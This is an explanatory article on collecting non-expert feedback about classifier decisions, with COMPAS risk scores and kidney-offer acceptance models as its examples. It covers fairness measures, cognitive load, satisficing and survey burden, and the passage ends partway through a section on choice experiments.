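# Collecting Non-Expert Feedback on Classifier Decisions Without Overloading People

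## What it means to ask non-experts about a classifier

A classifier is a model that assigns each case one of a fixed set of labels, such as "grant" or "refuse", or a risk score from 1 to 10. A case is one person or item that has been classified, together with its attributes, such as a loan applicant's income and debts. Courts, banks and hospitals use classifiers to make decisions or to advise the people who make them. Developers and auditors normally check a classifier against what later happened to the people it classified, or against the labels an expert would have given. Some also ask non-expert stakeholders, who are people whom the decisions affect or concern and who lack training in the domain (such as law or medicine), in machine learning, or in both. A rater is anyone, trained or not, who gives feedback on a classifier.

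### Two classifiers and the people they affect

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial risk assessment tool from Northpointe, now Equivant. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer a COMPAS questionnaire when the jail books them, and the software turns their answers into several scores. Northpointe intends the recidivism score, which runs from 1 to 10, to predict a new misdemeanor or felony within two years. It labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a study of more than 10,000 Broward County defendants by the news organisation ProPublica, reports that the county uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The defendant is the obvious non-expert stakeholder, and usually has no training in criminology or statistics.

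The other example comes from transplant medicine. When a deceased donor's kidney becomes available in the United States, a regional organ procurement organisation generates a ranked list of patients and notifies their hospitals in batches. Each hospital accepts or refuses the kidney for its patient. Martinez, Nasir and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Models for Kidney Offer Acceptance*, counted about 105 refusals for every acceptance in 14.2 million offers. The median position at which a kidney is accepted is 18th on the list, but the mean is 665th, because some kidneys are refused for thousands of patients while deteriorating on ice. Ashiku (2022), in *Identifying AI Opportunities in Donor Kidney Acceptance*, notes that more than a fifth of donated kidneys are discarded.

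Developers have therefore trained classifiers to predict whether a hospital will accept a particular kidney for a particular patient. These models predict what surgeons will do, which may not be what is best for the patient. Martinez and colleagues judged that even their best models were not ready for clinical use. Surgeons already see a related tool that estimates how long a patient would wait for another good offer and how likely the patient is to die in the meantime. Telukunta, Nadendla and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models*, date its national release to January 2023.

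Patients see little of this. Hospitals can decline a kidney on a patient's behalf and don't have to tell the patient, according to *Radical Transparency to Improve Equity in the Kidney Allocation System*. A 2026 federal rule changes this only slightly. Hospitals in one Medicare payment programme must now tell waitlisted Medicare patients within ten days when they become ineligible for offers, according to *Increasing Organ Transplant Access Performance Year 2 Model Update* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. But CMS dropped its proposals on notifying patients of declined offers, as ACDIS's *CMS issues final rule* reports. A patient who takes part in a feedback study may be seeing such decisions for the first time.

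Non-experts also differ among themselves. Telukunta, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement*, use the term "personal experts" for patients, donors and their families, who have picked up a basic understanding from their doctors and from each other. Members of the public recruited online have neither that understanding nor anything at stake. Most of the feedback these researchers have collected comes from the public.

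### Three different requests

A developer can ask a rater to supply the correct label, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again or whether a patient should take a particular kidney. The developer can instead show the rater the label the classifier gave (the outcome label) and ask whether they agree with it, or ask whether the system is fair. These three questions require different knowledge and produce different data.

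To supply a label, a rater has to know how the attributes bear on the answer. A kidney donor's file contains items such as a history of diabetes or cancer and the Kidney Donor Profile Index, a score from 0 to 100 where lower is better. Telukunta and Nadendla (2023), in *Towards Inclusive Fairness Evaluation via Eliciting Disagreement Feedback from Non-Expert Stakeholders*, argue that a non-expert cannot decide from such data whether to accept the kidney. They are probably right about the raw data, but non-experts can probably make the choice if they are told its likely consequences. *Transplant Trial Watch* describes an experiment in which Mehrotra and colleagues presented 605 patients with hypothetical offers, described by years of expected graft survival and years of further waiting. The average patient would take a kidney likely to last 6.5 years rather than wait two more years for one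 likely to last 11. Patients lack the knowledge to work out such consequences from creatinine levels and index scores.

Saying whether you agree with a decision is easier than saying how it should be made. Suppose a system recommends declining a kidney for someone who has spent years on dialysis. Another patient can object that the wait has already been too long, without being able to say how to weigh the donor's age against their medical history, because one good reason is enough to reject a proposed decision. Telukunta and Nadendla formalise this by assuming that each rater has an intrinsic label, the one they would have given, and disagrees whenever it differs from the outcome label. The rater reveals only whether they agree. If COMPAS gives a defendant an 8 and the rater disagrees, the intrinsic label could be any of the nine other scores.

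When there are only two labels, asking people whether they agree with a decision differs little from asking them for a label. A rater who disagrees with "decline" has in effect chosen "accept", though with less work and perhaps less thought. Disagreement can also be ambiguous. A patient who disagrees with a predicted refusal may mean that the surgeon would accept the kidney, or that the surgeon should. A developer who wants to use the answer has to specify which is meant.

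A question about fairness concerns the pattern across many cases, or the way the system reaches its decisions. A rater might agree with every refusal and still find it unfair that one group gets most of them. To answer, the rater needs some view of how the classifier treats different groups and some idea of what "fair" means, which the question leaves open. In the 2024 kidney survey, Telukunta and colleagues had members of the public rate the fairness of an acceptance predictor from 1 to 7. Researchers have also studied views of fairness indirectly. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) sort earlier studies into those that had people judge or relabel individual predictions, those that had them choose between models, and those that explained several fairness measures and asked which one people preferred.

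### Measuring a difference between groups

A group fairness measure is the difference in some rate between groups. Five rates matter most, and the COMPAS data include an example of each. ProPublica compared the scores of Black and white defendants with their arrests over the following two years, and counted both "medium" and "high" scores as "higher risk". "Higher risk" is called the positive label, even though it is undesirable.

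The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the positive label. Accuracy is the share whose label matched the outcome. The positive predictive value is the share of people with the positive label for whom it proved correct. The true positive rate is the share of rearrested people whom COMPAS had labelled higher risk, and the false positive rate is the corresponding share among people with no new arrest. The percentages below follow from ProPublica's counts.

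| | Black defendants | White defendants | Difference (points) | Usual name for equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 | | |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 | | |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 | | |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 | | |
| Selection rate | 58.8% | 34.8% | +24.0 | statistical parity |
| Accuracy | 63.8% | 67.0% | −3.2 | accuracy equality |
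| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% | +3.8 | predictive parity |
| True positive rate | 72.0% | 52.3% | +19.7 | equal opportunity |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% | +21.4 | predictive equality |

Telukunta and Nadendla, and some later papers from the same group, use "calibration" to mean equal positive predictive values. Chouldechova (2017), whom they cite for the term, distinguishes the two in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. She calls a score well calibrated if, at every value of the score, the same share of each group goes on to reoffend. Predictive parity (equal positive predictive values) compares those shares among everyone above a cutoff. A calibrated score can fail predictive parity because one group may have more 9s and 10s above the cutoff and the other more 5s and 6s. The two definitions coincide when the score has only two values.

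Accuracy alone can mislead, as it would with the kidney data. With 105 refusals per acceptance, a model that always predicted "no" would be right 99 percent of the time but would miss every acceptance. Martinez and colleagues instead used precision and recall, also called positive predictive value and true positive rate. When their best model predicted an acceptance, it was right for 39.8 percent of offers to white candidates and 25.5 percent of offers to Black candidates. It identified 1.8 percent of acceptances for white candidates and 1.0 percent for Black candidates, although the two groups accepted offers at about the same rate.

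All of these rates except the selection rate compare the outcome label with something else. ProPublica used arrests, and Martinez and colleagues used hospitals' answers. A feedback study can use the rater's intrinsic label instead. The formulas stay the same, but a "true positive rate" then measures how closely the classifier matches the rater's opinion, not how often it is factually wrong.

### Why anyone asks

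The outcome of a decision may become known only years later, or never. Hospitals have to follow a transplant recipient for two to five years to learn whether the transplant succeeded, as Telukunta, Rao and colleagues note, and nobody ever learns how a refused kidney would have done in the patient who did not get it. Outcomes are also missing for COMPAS, because a defendant who stays in jail has little opportunity to be arrested again, and arrest is only a stand-in for crime.

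Researchers on kidney placement have usually filled the gap with surgeons' decisions, which are not neutral labels. Telukunta and Nadendla describe herding, in which hospitals turn down a kidney because others have, and an optimism bias that leads surgeons to expect a better organ sooner than it comes. *Transplant Trial Watch* notes that refusal rates vary widely between hospitals and between clinicians. *Characterization of Transplant Center Decisions to Allocate Kidneys*, a cohort study, found that centres often skipped their own highest-priority patients, citing organ quality. Yet the recipients' expected survival was worse than the skipped patients' about as often as it was better. A classifier trained on such decisions will reproduce them, and an audit that uses the same decisions as its standard will find little wrong.

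Even with perfect records, someone would have to choose the measure. ProPublica called COMPAS biased because its false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Northpointe replied that the positive predictive values were about equal, as *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) recounts. Both were right about the numbers. Chouldechova showed that the conflict follows from an identity. If p is the share of a group that reoffends, then

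false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × true positive rate,

where PPV is the positive predictive value. In Broward County p was 51.4 percent for Black defendants and 39.4 percent for white defendants. Suppose a tool had a positive predictive value of 61 percent and a true positive rate of 65 percent in both groups. Its false positive rates would still be 44 percent and 27 percent. Only equal rates of reoffending or perfect prediction would remove the conflict in general, and neither is on offer.

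Which inequality a county should accept depends on how bad it is to jail someone who would have stayed out of trouble, compared with releasing someone who will not, and on who bears each mistake. The county can't derive either from the identity. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Luo and colleagues add that people subject to such decisions often have ideas of fairness that differ from the experts' standard measures. This seems the best reason to ask them, since medical or statistical training gives no special authority on what is fair.

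Non-experts' objections can be mistaken. Telukunta and colleagues report that 0.7 percent of Black patients receive a fully matched kidney, compared with 8.1 percent of white patients, and trace this largely to the greater diversity of immune markers among Black patients. Someone who sees only the refusals may reasonably suspect discrimination. In the same 2025 paper, members of the public judged the tool that surgeons now use to be unfair with respect to age, while clinicians see a medical reason for how it treats age. Such a disagreement can combine a mistake about medicine with a real difference of opinion about what older people are owed, and a rating of "unfair" is not enough to tell the two apart.

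### Three difficulties

Telukunta and Nadendla give three reasons why collecting this feedback is hard. Non-experts cannot make sense of technical attributes, which overload them and discourage them from taking part. Fine-grained scores are hard to tell apart. A rater may have no view on whether a defendant is a 7 or an 8, even though that step separates "medium" from "high" on the COMPAS scale. Stakeholders also hold diverse opinions, and a survey large enough to capture them costs too much.

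The cost depends a lot on who is asked. For the 2025 paper, Telukunta and colleagues recruited 85 people through the online platform Prolific for about 20 minutes each at $11.58 an hour, or roughly $330 in total pay. Recruiting 85 patients from a transplant waiting list would likely cost more.

Telukunta and Nadendla's argument depends most on the overload claim, since it is their main reason for asking raters only whether they agree, but they cite no study for it and do not measure it. They tested their method on existing answers from 400 crowd workers. Dressel and Farid had shown these workers short descriptions of defendants and asked whether each would commit another crime within two years. No patients took part, and nobody saw technical attributes of a kidney. The claim also combines two problems that may not occur together. People might struggle to understand a donor's file but keep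 answering, badly, or they might understand it well enough but quit because the task is tedious.

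## How a judging task overloads people, and how to detect it

Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on working memory, where people hold information while they use it. Telukunta and Nadendla assume that technical attributes push this demand beyond what non-experts can manage. Testing that assumption requires finding where in the task the load arises and distinguishing overloaded raters from those who lack some piece of knowledge or aren't making an effort.

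### From the file to the answer

Survey researchers commonly split answering a question into four stages: understanding it, searching memory, combining the results into a judgement and picking an answer. *Satisficing in Surveys* (Roberts and colleagues, 2019), a review of 141 studies, describes this model. A rater also has to take in a case, so it makes sense to count five steps.

People have to read the material before they can judge it, and vocabulary is the obvious obstacle. In *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020) showed people a confusion matrix filled with ProPublica's COMPAS data. A confusion matrix is a table that counts a classifier's right and wrong predictions, and the standard version labels its cells "true positive", "false positive" and so on. All 7 people they interviewed and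 98 percent of the 102 they surveyed had trouble with these terms. One participant asked, "what does true mean? Does it mean positive positive?"

The rater then has to remember what each item means. Someone who has forgotten that lower is better can't interpret a Kidney Donor Profile Index of 80. Remembering is harder when the items use different scales. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people while designing a fairness dashboard, and three found it confusing that its measures used different scales.

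Combining the items is probably the most demanding step. If a rater wants to know how often COMPAS labelled Black defendants "higher risk" when they had no new arrest, the rater must find 805 and 990 in ProPublica's counts, recognize that together they make up all Black defendants with no new arrest, add them, and divide 805 by 1,795 to get 45 percent. To compare white defendants, the rater must remember that figure while repeating every step. In the survey by Shen and colleagues, 54 percent of people could not tell in which direction to read the table, and 45 percent reported confusing everyone labelled high risk with those who were labelled high risk and also reoffended.

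The combined facts still don't determine whether a decision is right. Two of the five people Verheyden and colleagues interviewed understood the fairness measures but found it hard to say which mattered more. A clearer display would not have helped them much. Finally, the rater has to turn a view such as "too harsh" into one of the available answers, and more answers require finer distinctions.

### What fills working memory

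Cognitive load theory, from educational psychology, offers an explanation for why combining information is so hard. It starts from the premise that working memory has limited capacity (Kala and Ayas, 2023). The theory measures load by counting interacting elements, which are pieces of information that a person has to consider together. A reader can learn ten kidney terms from a glossary one at a time. But to decide whether a 60-year-old donor's kidney suits a 35-year-old who has waited four years, a rater has to weigh both ages, the wait and the patient's health at once.

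Cognitive load theory distinguishes intrinsic load, which comes from the material itself, from extraneous load, which comes from how it is presented. Some versions add a third kind for the effort of learning. Intrinsic load also depends on the person's expertise, according to *When Instructional Guidance is Needed*. Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023), in *A cognitive load theory approach to defining and measuring task complexity*, therefore argue that nobody can judge complexity from the material alone. For example, a surgeon may recognize a familiar pattern, such as a marginal kidney for a young patient, in what the patient sees as six separate facts.

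In a feedback study, replacing "false positive" with "labelled high risk but did not reoffend" reduces extraneous load without changing the question. Removing the donor's age from the file reduces intrinsic load, but the rater is then judging a different decision. The theory was developed with students in mind, and a rater who sees each case once has nothing to learn from that case. The limit on working memory should still apply to both students and raters.

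### Answers that are merely good enough

A rater who finds the task too demanding can leave, which survey researchers call break-off, or stay and save effort by giving answers that are merely good enough, which is called satisficing. Herbert Simon coined the term, and Krosnick and Alwin (1987) applied it to surveys. *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures in surveys* (Krosnick, 1991) gives the full account.

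Krosnick distinguished a weak and a strong form. In weak satisficing, people go through every stage but less thoroughly. They might take the first acceptable answer on the list, or agree with whatever statement the survey puts to them. Someone judging kidney offers might look at the donor's age and stop there. In strong satisficing, people skip stages altogether. They answer "don't know", choose at random, or give every item the same rating. As Roberts and colleagues write it, Krosnick's model is

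p(satisficing) = (a₁ × task difficulty) / (a₂ × ability × a₃ × motivation),

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are weights. The right-hand side can exceed 1, so it can't literally be a probability. It is better read as a claim about how the three factors work together. Because ability and motivation multiply, difficulty should do the most damage among raters who are low on both, and a simpler display should help a bored rater more than a keen one.

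Roberts and colleagues checked the model against studies published between 1987 and 2015. Task difficulty had a significant effect on answer quality in 58 of the 78 articles that examined it, motivation in 39 of 57 and ability in 39 of 64. Of the 64 articles that looked at more than one factor, only half reported an interaction. So the evidence for the three causes is fairly good, but it is much less certain that they multiply. Even the main effects may look stronger than they are, since journals favour positive results. Roberts and colleagues also noticed that researchers who find no effect usually conclude that people weren't satisficing in their survey, and rarely that the theory is wrong.

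### Six instruments

Researchers have several ways to detect overload and careless answering, but each misses some cases. The best known is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire in which people rate their own workload on six scales.

| Instrument | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | Mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, success and frustration, as the rater reports them | Which part of the task caused the load, and whether the rater understood |
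| Single effort rating | One self-report, short enough to repeat after every case | Where the effort came from |
| Response time | Seconds per case or page | Whether a slow rater was careful or lost, and a fast one fluent or careless |
| Identical answers down a grid | Runs of the same rating | Raters who really do think the same of every case |
| Attention check | Failure to follow a planted instruction, such as "select 5" | Attentive people who misunderstand |
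| Comprehension test | Right and wrong answers about the material | Why someone failed |

Averaging the six NASA-TLX items can hide a high rating for mental demand, the item that matters here. In Verheyden and colleagues' study of their finished dashboard, the median rating for mental demand was 7 out of 7. Participants sat at a computer with no deadline, so they reported less physical demand and time pressure. With the success item reversed so that a high number always means a harder task, the six means average about 4.4, which looks moderate.

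The evidence for indirect signs of careless answering is mixed. Roberts and colleagues found that "don't know" answers varied as satisficing theory predicts in 24 articles and in the opposite way in 8. Identical ratings matched the prediction in 15 articles and went the opposite way in 12, while the pace of answering matched it in 10 and went the opposite way in 8. A developer who deletes the fastest raters, or those who agreed with every decision, is therefore relying on weak evidence, and may be deleting people who were right to agree every time because the classifier is good.

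Attention checks have better support. Roberts and colleagues report that removing people who fail them can make estimates more reliable, and that the checks may sharpen attention to later questions. But the people removed may be the ones the task overloaded. Shen and colleagues dropped 91 of 574 participants from their main experiment for reasons that included failed checks, gibberish and previous experience with confusion matrices. Some of the gibberish may have come from people who had given up on the table.

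Comprehension tests come closest to measuring what a developer needs to know, but the form of the question changes the result. Verheyden and colleagues asked 70 people what an impact ratio of 0.75 means, first as a multiple-choice question and then in their own words, with the first question still on the screen. Forty chose the right definition, but 16 of them scored zero for their explanation. Of the 30 who chose wrong, 11 got full marks for theirs. The usual explanation, that multiple choice is too easy because people can guess or recognise an answer they could not have produced, could explain the first result but not the second, so a single question in either format is a poor guide to what one person knows.

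### What people understood when researchers tested them

The main experiment by Shen and colleagues shows how much presentation alone can affect people's answers. They randomly assigned 483 crowd workers to one of five displays of the same COMPAS results and asked them 11 questions. Four questions required finding a number, four required comparing groups or working out a percentage, and three required predicting what would happen to a new defendant.

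With the standard matrix, people got 6.65 questions right on average. Replacing the technical labels with plain ones such as "re-offended" and "labelled high risk" raised this to 8.18. Most of the gain came from the questions about finding a number. The improvement on comparisons and percentages was small and not statistically significant, as one would expect if plain words help with reading and recall but raters still have to combine the numbers themselves. Turning the relabelled table into a flow chart added another 0.73 correct answers, on the comparisons and predictions. A tree diagram did not help, and a bar chart helped only with predictions.

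People's ratings of how easy a display was did not always match how well they scored with it. Plain labels raised the ease rating from 2.9 to 5.1 out of 7. The flow chart produced the best scores but did not raise the rating and may have lowered it slightly, perhaps because the format was unfamiliar. A developer who chose between the two displays by asking people which was easier could have picked the one that produced worse scores. In a later user study, *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (2022), participants who worked with flow charts were still uncomfortable with questions about new cases. The paper suggests this was because the chart ran in one direction and the question in the other.

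In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people can understand a fairness rule from a plain description. They recruited Americans whose education and ethnicity roughly matched the census, and presented each rule as something a manager must follow, for instance when hiring. In the first study, 147 people read about statistical parity and then answered nine questions, getting 6.2 right on average. Seven of the nine were true/false or yes/no, so someone guessing would have got about four right.

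The second study gave each of 349 people one of four rules, now with pictures, and the average score was 53 percent. People with a bachelor's degree scored 14 points higher than those who had not finished high school. The hardest rule, on false negatives, required that the share of qualified candidates who do not get an offer be the same for men and women. People given this rule scored 11 points lower than those given statistical parity. Several participants said they didn't see why a manager would reject qualified candidates. The same rule could be worded positively, to require that equal shares of qualified men and women get offers. Saha and colleagues did not test that wording, but some of the difficulty may well come from the wording rather than the rule itself. The comparison between rules is rough because many of the questions measured comprehension poorly. Saha and colleagues removed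 the worst ones, which left only four of nine for this rule.

In the first study, people who felt confident about applying the rule tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.39), but in the second they did not. People who understood a rule less well also disliked it less. That correlation was only 0.11 in the second study, but if it holds more widely, some of the approval recorded in fairness surveys comes from people not understanding the rule.

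### FairAware

The dashboard that Verheyden and colleagues built is called FairAware. It displays how fairly a system suggests job vacancies to different groups of job seekers. It uses four measures:

- Group balance compares how often a group receives suggestions with the average.
- Impact ratio compares the group with the most favoured one.
- Consistency is the share of similar candidates who got the same recommendation.
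- What-if fairness is the share of candidates whose recommendation would change if, say, their gender did.

The dashboard also combines the four into an overall score, using weights that the user can change. The 10,000 candidates were artificial. The researchers had built in disadvantages, for example by giving women and people over 53 fewer skills on average, so they knew which biases a user ought to find.

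The participants were 35 human resources (HR) employees and 35 job seekers, recruited online for a session that took 71 minutes on average. They first completed a tutorial and a test of objective understanding, meaning what they could show they understood. They then spent about 17 minutes on three tasks: finding the most disadvantaged group for an attribute of their choice, setting the weights, and looking for the cause of a bias. Afterwards they repeated the test, filled in the NASA-TLX and rated how well they understood the tool.

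Forty-two of the 70 people found the most disadvantaged group. Few of the other 28 misread the dashboard. Fourteen named an attribute, such as gender, when the task asked for a group, such as women, and most of the rest gave vague answers. Only 4 named the wrong group. But the median test score was 43 percent, up from 40 percent before the tasks, and test scores did not predict who would succeed. The dashboard shows which group has the worst score, so people could find it without knowing what the score meant.

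People who found the task more demanding tended to think they understood less (a correlation of −0.43), but reported load had no significant correlation with objective understanding (−0.17). Felt and objective understanding were only weakly correlated (0.26). Felt understanding was more closely related to people's self-reported familiarity with fairness measures (0.51), which had no significant relationship with their test scores. The HR employees did no better than the job seekers on any measure.

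With 70 people, a correlation of −0.17 is compatible with anything from about −0.39 to 0.07, so load may well have reduced understanding somewhat. So many people gave mental demand the highest rating that the scale could not distinguish well between those who were overloaded and those who were merely busy. The test was also an imperfect measure of understanding, because 72 percent of its marks concerned the dashboard's overall score and some people lost marks for writing too little. Even so, the study doesn't justify treating a low load rating as a sign of comprehension, since a display can feel easy because it is familiar or because it hides the hard part.

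Twenty-two participants described feeling overwhelmed. The paper says this was far more common among job seekers, but its figures of 16 job seekers and 2 HR employees add up to only 18. The two groups' NASA-TLX scores did not differ significantly, so the questionnaire may have missed something that people wrote in their own words.

Verheyden and colleagues report that time spent on the task was the only significant predictor of finding the right group, though those who succeeded were also younger. Clicks and hovers did not predict success, since curious people and lost people both hover over explanations. The researchers recommend building short comprehension checks into the tool itself. For example, the tool could ask whether the fairness score would go up, go down or stay the same if a group's balance worsened, and give a brief explanation immediately to anyone who answers wrongly. They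 also suggest keeping explanations visible throughout, spreading the work over several shorter sessions, and giving more weight to the views of people who pass the checks. These checks have to be very short. In this study, the first round of questionnaires, which included the test, took 25 minutes, longer than the tasks themselves.

### Capacity, knowledge or motivation

Low scores alone don't show that a task overloaded people, because they may have lacked the knowledge it required. The clearest evidence that overload alone can lower accuracy comes from a task that needed no special knowledge. Tegen, Davidsson and Persson (2023), in *Human Factors in Interactive Online Machine Learning*, had 18 volunteers correct a classifier's labels for pictures of cats and dogs. The volunteers saw one picture at a time, then three, six and nine, with four seconds for each screen. Their answers were fairly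 accurate with one or three pictures, but got worse with six and worse still with nine. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the decline, because the same people had done well a few minutes earlier. However, they may have been getting tired, since the hardest screens came last, and labeling nine pictures in four seconds tests speed as much as working memory. The system also recorded its own guess as the volunteer's answer whenever the volunteer did nothing, so the data didn't distinguish people who were too overloaded to respond from those who agreed.

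Lack of knowledge clearly matters too. Plain labels may have helped in the experiment by Shen and colleagues either because people no longer had to know what "false positive" meant or because they no longer had to keep translating it. The flow chart used the same plain words as the table, so its smaller benefit is better evidence of reduced load. People with more education had a better understanding of the rules that Saha and colleagues tested, but education goes along with reading skill and practice at taking tests. Experience in HR did not help with FairAware, so knowing the field in which a classifier works does not seem to teach people to read fairness measures. In cognitive load theory, overload and lack of knowledge are connected, because knowledge lets an expert handle several facts as one. They still need different remedies, since a tidier layout won't help a patient who has never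 heard of creatinine.

Motivation is the hardest to rule out. Shen and colleagues paid $2 plus up to $2 more for correct answers, and people with the standard matrix still got four of the 11 questions wrong. The bonus evidently did not make the table clear, but without a group on flat pay, we can't tell how much it helped. In both studies by Saha and colleagues, participants who admitted to using their own idea of fairness instead of the stated rule were less able to explain the rule. The researchers conclude that these people had not understood the rule, rather than that they rejected it out of dislike. But someone who never tried to follow the rule would also explain it badly. The FairAware result on time is also ambiguous, because the people who spent longer may have cared more, or those who were lost may have given up sooner.

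None of these studies varied capacity, knowledge and motivation separately, and none used a donor's file. A developer could vary all three in a pilot by randomly assigning each rater either a bonus for correct answers or flat pay, a glossary or none, and a full or shortened file. All raters would answer the same few comprehension questions about attributes that appear in both files. If the bonus raises scores, some raters had not been trying. If the glossary raises scores, some lacked knowledge. If the shorter file raises scores even among raters who have both the bonus and the glossary, the full file was probably too much to hold in mind, and the developer has to decide which attributes raters can do without.

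## Whether burden drives people away

Response burden is the total effort of answering a survey, in time, difficulty and discomfort. Telukunta and Nadendla argue that technical attributes raise this burden so much that non-experts stop taking part. Survey researchers have tested many times whether burden drives people away, mostly by varying the length of a questionnaire. They found that longer surveys do lose people, but often not many, and that people's interest in the questions seems to matter at least as much as the effort.

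### Four ways to lose an answer

Patients invited to judge kidney decisions can ignore the invitation, break off partway, skip some cases, or answer every case with little thought. A developer can see some of these losses more easily than others. People who ignore the invitation leave no answers, while those who break off leave a few, often including their age and education if the survey asks for these first. Skipped cases show up as gaps, but careless answers, the result of satisficing, look like any others.

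Technical attributes can't explain all four. Someone who ignores the invitation has never seen the donor's file, so only what the invitation mentions, usually the topic and the expected time, can put them off. A developer can only tell whether the file itself drives people away by looking at what happens after people open it.

### Stated length and the decision to start

Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, told people that a web survey would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Later papers report the results as 75, 65 and 62 percent, but their descriptions of what these figures count differ. Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues (2025), in *Surely Shorter is Better?*, describe them as the shares of people who started the survey. Lugtig and Luiten (2021), in *Do shorter stated survey length and inclusion of a QR code*, call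 them response rates, which normally leave out most people who start but don't finish.

The figures are more likely to be the share of invited people who started the survey. Galesic's *Dropouts on the Web* (2006) describes another Croatian web survey with the same three stated lengths, in which nearly a third of those who began the 10-minute version left before the end, so it would be surprising if 75 percent of everyone invited to a similar survey had finished it. If so, raising the stated length from 10 to 20 minutes lowered the share who started by 10 percentage points, and raising it to 30 minutes lowered it by only 3 more. Galesic and Bosnjak report that fewer people completed the longer versions too.

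Differences of a few minutes seem to matter less. Lugtig and Luiten varied the stated length of a Dutch consumer confidence survey, which takes about eight minutes, in letters to some 4,300 people. The letters gave the length as five minutes, ten minutes or "a short questionnaire", or did not mention it. Between 43 and 46 percent of each group started the survey, and between 4 and 6 percent of starters broke off, with no significant differences between groups. The device mattered more, with 9.2 percent of people on smartphones breaking off compared with 3.8 percent on computers. *Effects of questionnaire length* (Sandelin, 2022) cites several web studies in which length made no difference to participation when the invitation did not mention it.

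Making a survey much longer can greatly reduce the response rate. Hanson and colleagues describe an experiment by Marcus and others in which 31 percent of people answered a 91-item web survey and 19 percent answered a 359-item one. But they also cite a review of 25 comparisons of paper questionnaires, only six of which found a significantly lower response rate for the longer version.

### Leaving partway

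*Dropouts on the Web* is more informative about break-off because its survey recorded how people felt as they went along. Galesic gave 958 unemployed people about 180 questions on 20 pages, nearly all in random order. After each page, they rated how interesting and how burdensome it had been from 1 to 7. Everyone had the same questionnaire, but the 10-minute group saw a message after five pages saying that the main part was over and they could continue if they wished. The 20-minute group saw it after 12 pages.

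The share of people who left before the end of their main part was 31.8 percent in the group promised 10 minutes, 43.2 percent in the 20-minute group and 53.2 percent in the 30-minute group. The longer promised time may not explain all of this difference, because the main parts were also longer, at 5, 12 and 20 pages, and each extra page was another chance to leave. In all three groups, people left fastest at the start. About 30 percent of all respondents had left after roughly four pages, and the rate slowed after that.

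People whose interest was above the median had a 43 percent lower risk of leaving than the rest, and people who felt above-median burden had a 24 percent higher risk. Neither a prize draw nor a promise of early access to the results made a significant difference. Galesic assigned the stated lengths and incentives at random but could not assign interest or burden, and people who already wanted to leave may have rated every page worse. Burden was also low throughout. At the start, those who later left rated it 1.77 on average and those who stayed rated it 1.53, so we can't tell from this survey what happens when a task is very hard.

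People's answers got worse before they left. On the last page before leaving, they answered 89 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent on their other pages, and their replies to open questions were 49 characters long instead of 95. After an enjoyable page, people gave fuller answers on the next one. Galesic and Bosnjak also found that people answered later questions faster, more briefly and more uniformly. Their study had also randomised the order of the questions, so the content of the later ones does not explain the decline. Break-off and careless answering therefore seem to be partly the same process, and a developer who counts only the people who left will miss the decline in the answers.

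### Cutting 50 minutes to 35

The experiment by Hanson and colleagues is the best evidence that a long questionnaire need not do much harm. The European Social Survey, which studies attitudes in about 30 countries, was considering replacing interviews with questionnaires that people fill in themselves. In 2021, the researchers invited 4,000 households in Austria to take part. Half were invited to fill in the full questionnaire, which had 274 questions and was announced as taking 50 minutes. The other half were invited to fill in a version with 182 questions, announced as taking 35 minutes. Both versions took people about 10 minutes longer than announced.

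The response rate was 33.6 percent for the full version and 37.8 percent for the short one. Cutting a third of the questions therefore brought in about an eighth more respondents but changed little else. Among people who answered online, 12 percent broke off from the full version and 13 percent from the short one. Of the 121 questions compared, people skipped an average of 3.4 in the full version and 3.2 in the short one. The uniformity of the answers and the mix of respondents did not differ significantly between the versions.

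Conditions were favourable, since every household received €5 in advance and the promise of a €10 or €25 voucher, the letters came from research institutes, and the questionnaire was simple to fill in. Both versions were also long. Revilla and Höhne (2020) asked members of two German online panels for the longest survey they would accept in *How long do respondents think online surveys should be?*, and the averages were between 23 and 29 minutes. A third of the Austrians answered a survey about twice that long, so people evidently tolerate more than they say they would. But many who refused 50 minutes would also have refused 35, and a cut to 10 might have made a bigger difference.

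### More facts in each choice

A donor's file may take only a minute to read but still contain too much to weigh up. Choice experiments address this problem more directly than length experiments do. In a choice experiment, also called a conjoint experiment, people repeatedly choose between two invented options, such as election candidates, whose attributes the researcher varies at random. An attribute's effect is the average change in the probability of choosing an option when that attribute changes. If people stop paying attention, the effect should shrink towards zero.

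Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the breaking point?*, used this to find out how many attributes people can handle. Adding attributes can change people's choices for reasons other than overload. For example, if people prefer a candidate from their own party partly because they guess the candidate's view on health care, party will matter less once the table states that view, even to someone reading carefully. The researchers therefore looked for filler attributes that people could not guess from the four main ones, such as the name of a candidate's famous relative.

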